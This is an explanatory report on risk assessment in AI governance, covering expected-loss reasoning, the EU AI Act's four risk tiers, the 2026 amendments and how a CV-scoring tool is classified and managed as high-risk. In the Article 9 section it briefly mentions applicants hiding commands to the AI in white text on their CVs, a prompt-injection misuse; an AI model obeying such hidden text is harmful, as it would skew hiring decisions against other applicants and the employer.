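# Risk assessment in the governance of general-purpose AI: the EU AI Act's risk tiers and company safety commitments

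## What risk assessment is and why rules are tied to it

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity could do, how likely and how severe that harm is, and whether the result is acceptable. Engineers have long relied on it in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. Governments and companies now use it to govern artificial intelligence, particularly to decide how much a developer must do before and after releasing a product. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, sorts uses of AI into four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and attaches heavier duties to the higher tiers. The Act has separate rules for the large models behind products such as chatbots. Many of the companies that build those models have also published safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has become more dangerous.

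In each of these arrangements, a duty depends on a judgement about risk. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as safety engineers do. General management standards define it more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. If an AI system might injure someone who then sues, the possible lawsuit is a risk to the company under the broader definition, but the Act's definition concerns the injury.

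### The steps of an assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares the practice of AI developers with the standards that older industries follow, mainly those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under those standards, an organisation begins with planning, where it writes down what the product is for, who will use it and how much risk it would accept. It then identifies risks by listing the sources of harm and the events that could follow from them, and analyses them by estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. Finally, it evaluates the result against the limit it set during planning. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The limit needs to be set first because a company that has already seen the results can always choose a limit that its product meets.

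*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) limits risk assessment to identifying and analysing risks. A wider definition, which also includes judging which risks are acceptable, is more useful for governance because duties usually depend on that judgement.

Older industries often express acceptable risk as a number. As Ziosi and colleagues recount, the US aviation standard allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found no numerical definition of acceptable risk in the AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST or the Council of Europe's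 AI convention. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A capability shows that a harm is possible, but not how often anyone will cause it.

### Why the sum is unreliable for rare, severe harms

An invented example shows how the two halves of the definition combine. Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers customers' questions and also writes computer code, and suppose an assessor considers just two harms over one year. One is that the assistant gives customers wrong advice and causes them losses. The assessor puts the probability at 50% and the cost at €200,000. The other is that an attacker uses the assistant to help shut down a regional power grid. Here the probability is 1 in 100,000 and the cost €10 billion. Multiplying each probability by its cost gives the expected loss:

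Wrong advice: 0.5 × €200,000 = €100,000

Grid attack: 0.00001 × €10,000,000,000 = €100,000

The two risks are equal and together total €200,000 a year. It is hard to know whether the inputs to this simple calculation are reliable.

The company has complaint records for wrong advice, which might put the probability between 40% and 60% and the expected loss between €80,000 and €120,000. It has no records for the grid attack, because it has never happened. Suppose the company asks three experts for the probability, and they answer 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss from the attack could then be anywhere from €1,000 to €10 million, so almost all the uncertainty in the combined expected loss comes from this one harm. Averaging the experts' estimates does not help much, because the average expected loss is about €3.4 million with the most pessimistic expert included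 and about €50,000 without.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs €500,000 a year and halves the probability of the attack. It prevents €50,000 of expected loss a year on the middle expert's estimate, far less than it costs, but about €1.7 million on the average of the three. Experience will not soon show which estimate is right, because ten years without an attack would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a probability as high as about 26% a year.

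Another problem with adding the harms together is that the company could offset a greater danger to the power grid by giving better customer advice. Some risk standards permit such trade-offs, but Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and do not state a total. They also treat it as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. ISO's standards do not require a single figure, which can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. An assessor may instead give a range, a probability distribution or a grid of likelihood against severity.

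One response is to stop using the calculation where it is least reliable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, takes this approach. It recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before release, with capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. It also concedes that what could trigger a catastrophe remains poorly understood. With a threshold, the assessor doesn't have to defend a figure such as 1 in 100,000, but somebody still has to decide where to set the threshold.

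### Models, systems and the problem of no single use

AI law distinguishes between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. An AI system is the product people use, which may combine such a model with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. The same model can be part of a homework app, a bank's help desk and a recruiter's tool for sorting job applications. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work. The model's provider may never have heard of the recruiter, who probably knows little about how the model was trained.

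This division is awkward for risk assessment, which normally starts from a product's intended use. An assessor who knows what a pacemaker is for can work out who will depend on it, under what conditions, and what counts as a failure. A general-purpose model offers no such starting point, so its provider has to consider intended uses, unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. What the model can do also changes with the user's instructions and the tools that others connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

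Testing has the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts for governments, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. In one experiment it cites, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the original models. A company that builds a friendlier chatbot on somebody else's model could therefore raise the risk without the increase showing up in standard tests. A fault in one widely used model can also spread to every product that contains it.

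### The case for tying duties to risk

The main argument for tying rules to risk is proportionality. If the same rules covered a spam filter and a tool that diagnoses cancer, they would either add costs for the spam filter without making anyone safer or be too weak to subject the diagnostic tool to serious scrutiny. Recital 26 of the AI Act gives this reason for the Act's approach, stating that the type and content of the rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks. Proportionality is also legally required of the EU, because the Treaty on European Union bars it from doing more than its objectives require.

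Rules also require risk assessments because developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Requiring developers to assess risks and show the results to a regulator reveals some of this evidence. But there is reason to be cautious about relying on developers, because they profit from a release while other people bear much of the harm, and a company that delays for extra testing may lose customers to one that does not. Developers may be best placed to do the assessment, but they should not necessarily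 have the final say on it.

Assessment also makes somebody decide whether a product should go out. A board or regulator receives a document and must approve, refuse or ask for more, whereas products that aren't assessed tend to go out when they are ready to sell. Canada's federal government, for example, requires a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before any federal project can automate decisions about people, as Irigoyen and colleagues describe. The score places the project on one of four levels. The lowest requires basic documentation, while the highest, which covers matters such as parole, requires external peer review and a human who can override the system.

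### Two designs

Rules can tie duties to risk in two different ways, and much of the disagreement about risk-based rules comes from confusing the two.

The AI Act classifies AI systems in advance, meaning that the legislator judges whole classes of use and writes the result into law. For example, the Act lists recruitment as high-risk, with an exemption for minor tasks, so the provider of a tool for sorting job applications can learn the tool's tier without measuring how dangerous the tool is. The provider must then manage the tool's particular risks, but for the most part that work comes after the classification and does not change it.

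When a provider assesses its own models, it follows a procedure set by law or by company policy, and the safeguards depend on what it finds in each model. Company safety frameworks work this way, as do the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, although the Act first selects those models largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Two models of the same size can have different safeguards if one is much better at, for example, writing malicious code.

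Classification in advance goes wrong when a system is much safer or more dangerous than others of its class, but anyone can check it. A court can establish, for example, whether a tool sorts job applications. Assessment by the provider can keep up with a technology that changes every few months, but it goes wrong when the tests miss something or the assessor has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders may be unable to tell. It also has a short record. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and report that evidence on how well such practices work in the real world remains limited. They add that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

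### Objections and replies

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the AI Act is not truly risk-based. Levy and Perl cite him on its rigid, predefined tiers and on providers largely certifying their own compliance. Ebers also argues that the legislature never explained with evidence why some uses went on the high-risk list and others did not, and that several were added during political negotiations. The list can cover a tool that only finds duplicate records, so that its provider must show that an exemption applies, and it can miss health software that affects patients but does not legally count as a medical device. The Act also considers harms without properly accounting for benefits, so it is unclear whether doctors may use an opaque system that is more accurate than a transparent one. Ebers would keep regulation by risk, but he wants the European Commission to use its powers to amend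 and interpret the Act so that the categories rest on evidence.

The best reply is legal certainty. With a fixed list, a company knows its obligations before it spends money on development, and authorities in 27 countries can treat like cases alike. Case-by-case classification would leave the decisive judgement to the party that gains from a low rating. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. A legislature that insisted on measured probabilities could not regulate many uses of AI, because those measurements do not exist. These arguments support having a list more than they support its particular entries, and Ebers seems right that lawmakers should have explained those entries better.

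Levy and Perl propose a way to supply the missing measurement. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies, and statistical tests would then establish whether a system stays below it. This usefully separates a political choice from a technical finding. But the tests estimate how often small random changes to an input cause an error and do not cover deliberate attacks. They may suit a car's automatic braking, but they would not settle the grid example, where someone is trying to cause harm.

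Another objection, made by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, is that the EU confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They examined the Commission's 2021 proposal, under which a high-risk system would count as trustworthy once it had passed an assessment before going on sale. They argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time through controls, communication and accountability, and that it is a property of the institution using the system as well as of the technology. They confined their analysis to public bodies, where the point is strongest because citizens cannot take a benefits claim elsewhere. They also object that the proposal largely left developers to decide which risks were acceptable.

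Part of this criticism can be answered. The Act as adopted requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. Any product law also needs a yes-or-no decision at the moment of sale, and requiring one doesn't imply that trust is a yes-or-no matter. The complaint about who decides is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to general-purpose models, where much more depends on the provider's own assessment.

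The most basic objection to risk-based rules is that fundamental rights should not be weighed against benefits at all. A recruitment tool might screen 10,000 applicants, find better candidates for employers and reject 50 people because of their ethnic origin. The total benefits might exceed the harm, but in law each of the 50 has been wronged, and the gains to everyone else are no defence. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* contrasts the Act with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which starts from individual rights, and concludes that the move to a risk-based approach weakens the protection of human rights. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, see the Act as a mixture of product safety law and rights protection that may deliver too little of both.

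Data protection law differs less from the AI Act than it seems to, because the GDPR also requires an impact assessment when processing personal data poses a high risk. European law also weighs most rights against other interests, with a few exceptions such as human dignity. More importantly, a risk tier determines how much care a provider must take beforehand, and the rejected applicant keeps their claim under equality law, which applies alongside the Act. On this view, the two approaches serve different purposes, and the danger is in treating compliance with one as proof of compliance with the other.

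That still leaves the systems that are never classified as high-risk. For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment, and warned that the Act's broad definitions could open loopholes. Ziosi and colleagues note more generally that companies can game the definitions in classification schemes to reduce their obligations. A provider that persuades itself its recruitment tool falls outside the high-risk definition escapes the duty to look for discrimination, and applicants may never learn that they had a claim.

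## The EU AI Act's four risk tiers and what each requires

The European Commission, which proposed the AI Act and supervises parts of it, explains the law with a pyramid of four risk tiers. The top tier contains practices that the Act bans because their risk is unacceptable. The second covers high-risk uses such as recruitment, which carry the heaviest duties. The third covers limited-risk systems such as chatbots, where the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. The bottom tier covers everything else, from spam filters to video games. The pyramid appears on the Commission's *AI Act* page and in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. The table includes the amendments of July 2026.

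| Tier | What puts a system there | Examples | Main duty | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A practice listed in Article 5 | Social scoring, fake nudes of real people | Do not sell or use it | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for intimate images and child sexual abuse material) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High | A use listed in Annex III, or a safety role in a product under the laws in Annex I | CV sorting, exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery | The heaviest duties short of a ban | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | €15 million or 3% |
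| Limited | A function listed in Article 50 | Chatbots, deepfakes | Inform people and mark AI output | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by older systems) | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal | None of the above | Spam filters, video games | Only staff AI literacy, which every tier shares | 2 February 2025 | None set in the Act |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The 2026 amendments added a category of small mid-caps, which the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as slightly larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. The lower figure applies to them too, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million for failing to label a deepfake and up to €35 million for selling a social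 scoring system. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limits would be €300 million and €700 million.

### The pyramid and the legal text

The pyramid is the Commission's summary, and the Act has a different structure. Article 1(2) lists prohibitions of certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for certain systems and rules for general-purpose models, in the version given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Of the pyramid's four labels, only "high-risk" is a legal category in the Act's articles. Nobody has to classify a system as limited-risk or minimal-risk. The duties in Article 50 apply if a system does something listed there.

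One system can carry duties from two tiers, because the transparency duties in Article 50 apply in addition to the high-risk requirements (Article 50(6)). An AI interviewer that questions job applicants is high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine. An employer generally may not use AI to infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, but a shop might lawfully use similar software on its customers. The shop's system would be high-risk, and the shop would have to tell customers about it.

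The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, outside the four risk tiers. Their providers have duties that do not depend on any one use, so a company that trains a model and runs a chatbot on it has one set of duties for the model and another for the chatbot. Article 2 excludes from the Act AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as systems that exist solely for scientific research. People who use AI in their private lives have no duties as deployers.

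### Unacceptable risk

Article 5 mostly bans practices rather than technologies, so the same face recognition software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. The article now has ten lettered points, but the Commission counts nine prohibited practices because it treats intimate images and child sexual abuse material as one.

One ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and another covers exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For the ban on manipulation to apply, the technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. A sales chatbot that exaggerates the qualities of a phone would probably not meet these conditions, but one that finds people in debt and steers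 them into ruinous loans might.

Social scoring means rating people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personality. Article 5 bans it if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Ordinary credit scoring is usually classed as high-risk rather than banned. The Act also bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

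The other older bans mainly concern faces and bodies:

- Nobody may build a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV.
- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may use biometric data to deduce an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of biometric data remains legal.
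- Police may not use live facial recognition, or similar remote identification, in public spaces unless an exception applies.

The exceptions for police are substantial. They cover searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, efforts to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and searches for suspects in certain listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police can begin first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them.

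A fixed list makes classification easier to check, but some of these tests leave a lot of room for argument. According to *Prohibited practices*, published by the German network regulator (the Bundesnetzagentur), Article 5 must be assessed case by case, and the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans are not binding. A lawyer can quickly tell whether an employer is reading employees' emotions, but it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot's persuasion has "appreciably" impaired somebody's judgement.

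### The ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The main targets are "nudification" apps, which can turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. According to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, the Irish MEP Michael McNamara led the effort as rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through Parliament.

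For providers, the ban covers apps made for this purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A general image generator could therefore be banned because its filters are weak. Unusually for the AI Act, whether such a system is banned depends on how well its provider has controlled a risk.

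The amending law's recitals, which explain its aims, give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them. What counts as sufficiently unlikely is unclear for a service that generates millions of images a day, because even a failure rate of one in a million would produce several illegal images daily. The Commission's draft guidelines may help, but providers had to comply before they were final. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that the draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

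The ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, other clearly unrealistic depictions, or medical uses with the patient's consent. National law may also allow investigators to generate abuse material for criminal proceedings, or testers to check whether a system would produce it.

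A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is not normally a deployer, because the Act does not cover private use. Criminal law may apply, but the AI Act puts most of the pressure on providers. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but it suggests that the threat of a fine was not enough to make most of these sites withdraw beforehand.

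### High risk

The high-risk tier covers uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but that the legislature considered worth allowing under strict conditions. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan. This tier has the strictest requirements of any that the Act permits, including testing and human oversight, but they do not yet apply.

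### Limited risk and Article 50

The name "limited risk" is slightly misleading, because a convincing deepfake can be part of a very large fraud. Article 50 addresses one danger, that people do not realise they are dealing with AI or looking at something it made, by requiring that they be told.

Providers of chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, limits the duty to genuine two-way exchanges, which excludes systems that only collect data or send automated responses. The duty also does not apply if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly, so a provider would be unwise to assume that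 everyone recognises a chatbot.

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. A mark could be a faint pattern in an image's pixels or a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which people would not normally notice. The requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible, and does not cover source code, very short sequences of characters or help with standard editing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that such marks make AI writing worse.

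Deployers must disclose deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear, so the provider's hidden mark isn't sufficient. Suppose an advertising agency generates a video in which a real actor appears to praise a product. The provider of the video generator must mark the file in a machine-readable format, and the agency must tell viewers that the video is artificial by the time they first see it. For evidently satirical or artistic works, a more discreet notice is enough. Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must also inform the people exposed to them.

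The duty to label AI-generated text is much narrower, covering only text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. It does not apply if someone has reviewed the substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check does not count as review. Most newspapers with editors should qualify for this exception, so the duty mainly affects publishers that release AI text without reviewing it properly.

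These duties all began on 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the EU market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark their systems' output. The extension did not cover chatbot notices or deepfake labels.

Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules by following a voluntary code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that do not sign the code must use other, equally adequate means.

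### Minimal risk

A system is minimal-risk if it does nothing that the Act bans, lists as high-risk or covers in Article 50. The Act barely regulates such systems, and the Council describes two examples, spam filters and AI-powered games, as unregulated. However, Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, which previously required companies to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as best they could. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching it, although countries can introduce their own penalties.

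Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, under which a company could apply some of the high-risk requirements to a system that is not legally required to meet them. For instance, a company might keep technical documentation for a customer service tool or test it for accuracy. Codes can also cover energy use, accessibility and effects on vulnerable people.

The AI Act adds very little regulation for minimal-risk systems, but other laws still apply. A spam filter that reads people's emails must comply with the GDPR, and a game that misleads children into spending money could break consumer protection law. Nobody has to apply for minimal-risk status, so the authorities have no complete list of these systems.

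### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

In October 2020, EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal prohibited four practices and set no separate duties for general-purpose models. The four-tier pyramid dates from this period, which helps explain why it doesn't include those models.

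The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament followed in June 2023, and general-purpose models became one of the main subjects of the negotiations. After three days of talks, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. The agreed text prohibited eight practices and included a chapter on general-purpose models. The Council formally adopted it on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

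The Act takes effect in stages. The prohibitions and the AI literacy duty began to apply in February 2025, followed by the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those for the high-risk uses in Annex III, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products were due a year later.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The deadlines for high-risk systems proved too ambitious. European standards bodies were late with the harmonised standards. Companies that follow these technical specifications are legally presumed to comply. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities and procedures for checking systems. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

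Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. On 16 June it approved a text agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

It postponed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It also added the ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and gave older generative systems the extra four months to meet the marking requirement. A narrower definition of "safety component" now keeps a product's AI out of the high-risk tier if the AI only adds convenience or improves performance and its failure would not endanger anyone. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly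 to AI in machinery, because the Commission will write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained wider powers over systems built on them.

The law firm Cooley notes that the Commission had proposed to end the registration of systems whose providers rely on an exemption from the high-risk tier. Parliament and the Council kept registration but reduced the information required, so regulators can still see which companies have exempted themselves.

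### The argument over the delay

In July 2025, well before the Commission made its proposal, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. They mainly complained that they could not prepare for rules whose details were still unclear. The European Parliament and Council accepted much of this reasoning. According to the recitals, keeping the original date without standards or national authorities in place would have raised compliance costs unjustifiably. A company could have paid for testing and documentation in early 2026, only to find that the final standard required something different.

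In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but were concerned about how postponing the core high-risk rules would affect people. They suggested keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. Civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider package of digital reforms as a retreat from existing protections. Under the new dates, employers can use AI recruitment tools without the Act's high-risk safeguards until December 2027, although equality and data protection law still apply.

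The case for some delay was strong by 2026, since a duty to meet an unwritten standard is hard to follow and enforce. But that does not justify delaying every duty equally. A company does not need a technical standard to tell a job applicant that a high-risk system is assessing them. Delaying rules because standards are late could also reward companies for slow progress on standards that they help write. The final law partly addresses this problem. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless the legislature changes the law.

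The delay could also have effects well beyond 2027. The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Under the amended law's recitals, this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold later. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements if its design stayed the same. Since AI products change often, many will probably lose the exemption fairly quickly, but providers would have a reason to avoid significant improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline already in the 2024 Act.

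## High-risk systems, and when a general-purpose chatbot becomes one

The AI Act's high-risk rules start in December 2027 for most uses, and a company preparing for them first has to determine whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6, a system can enter this tier through product safety law or through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. This approach works well for software that does one job but is harder to apply to a chatbot sold as an assistant for almost anything.

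### Safety components of regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices, lifts and toys, or a safety component of one. Second, the product must need an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans will usually meet both conditions, because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside check. An app that counts steps will usually meet neither.

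Under the narrower definition, a program that decides which of six lifts answers a call is probably not a safety component, but it would be if a fault could open the doors between floors. The amended article, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

Section B of Annex I covers road and farm vehicles, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and now machinery. For these products, the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to the product laws. Makers of the products in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, must follow both the AI Act and the product laws. To reduce duplication, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because a product law already gives equal protection.

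### Sensitive uses

*Annex III*, a plain-language version of the annex by the software consultancy INNOQ, names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because it works in one of them. In education, the list includes software that decides on admissions or marks exams, but not software that draws up the timetable.

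The Commission can add a use to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The criteria in Article 7 include how many people a system could affect, whether they can avoid it and whether anyone can reverse the result. They also include the size and likelihood of the system's benefits, which partly answers Ebers's complaint that the Act neglects benefits. But the Commission weighs benefits only when it changes the list, so a provider whose system is on the list cannot avoid the high-risk tier by showing that the system does more good than harm.

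### The four exemptions

Suppose a small software company develops a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for a vacancy. Annex III includes recruitment because AI can perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination in hiring, according to the European Commission's *Employment* page.

The company might hope to rely on Article 6(3), which exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. A system qualifies if its intended purpose is one of the following:

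- to perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format;
- to improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's interview notes;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- to prepare for an assessment, for example by translating applicants' certificates.

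None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Under the GDPR, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or financial situation. The exemptions are for systems that have little influence on a decision, but a profile is already a judgement about the person, and whoever makes the final decision is likely to rely on it. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications and ten interview slots will probably never read the CV that the tool ranked 380th.

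The scoring tool is therefore high-risk. The European Commission also classifies a tool that matches jobseekers with vacancies as high-risk, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The company cannot avoid the tier by promising that a recruiter will make the final choice. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement alone does not change the classification. It matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement on finished work. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* warns that the Commission also presumes shift-scheduling algorithms and background-check scores are high-risk, although employers may see them as routine.

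If the company removed the scores and sold software that only rearranged CVs into a standard layout, it could probably use an exemption. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* includes classifying documents and reorganising information without assessing the case among its examples of exempt tasks. The company would decide for itself whether it qualified, but Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that it would have to record why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exemption applies and why the system does not profile anyone.

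The provider would also have to register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from this entry, which still shows which exemption the provider has claimed. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and rejected applicants have no right to it, which makes a doubtful exemption harder to challenge from outside.

### Managing the risks

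*Article 9*, in the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, sets out a risk management process that resembles the ISO cycle and continues throughout the system's life.

The CV company would first list the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. The tool might give lower scores to people who have taken career breaks, which would disadvantage many women, or undervalue qualifications from abroad. The company would then estimate these risks and those from foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might automatically reject everyone who scores below 60, although the instructions require a recruiter to read each application, or applicants might hide commands to the AI in white text on their CVs. Once the tool is on sale, the company also has to consider what it learns from actual use.

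Article 9 requires the company first to eliminate or reduce the risks through the tool's design, as far as technically feasible, so it cannot rely on a warning in the manual when a feasible design change would fix the problem. It must then add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate, and give employers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

The provider then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. If it is not, the provider must reduce it further and reassess the system. Requiring an overall judgement goes further than most AI developers' frameworks, which assess risks one at a time. But the provider makes that judgement itself, and the process covers only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The process does not make the provider responsible for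 an employer who ignores the scores and discriminates.

Before selling a system, providers must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. Suppose the CV company tests its tool on 2,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters considered qualified, half of whom had taken a career break. It decides beforehand that the two groups' shortlisting rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. In the first test, the tool shortlists 60% of those without a break and 45% of those with one. The company stops the tool from using employment dates and tests it on a new sample of the same size. The rates are now 58% and 54%, a gap of 4 points, so the tool passes.

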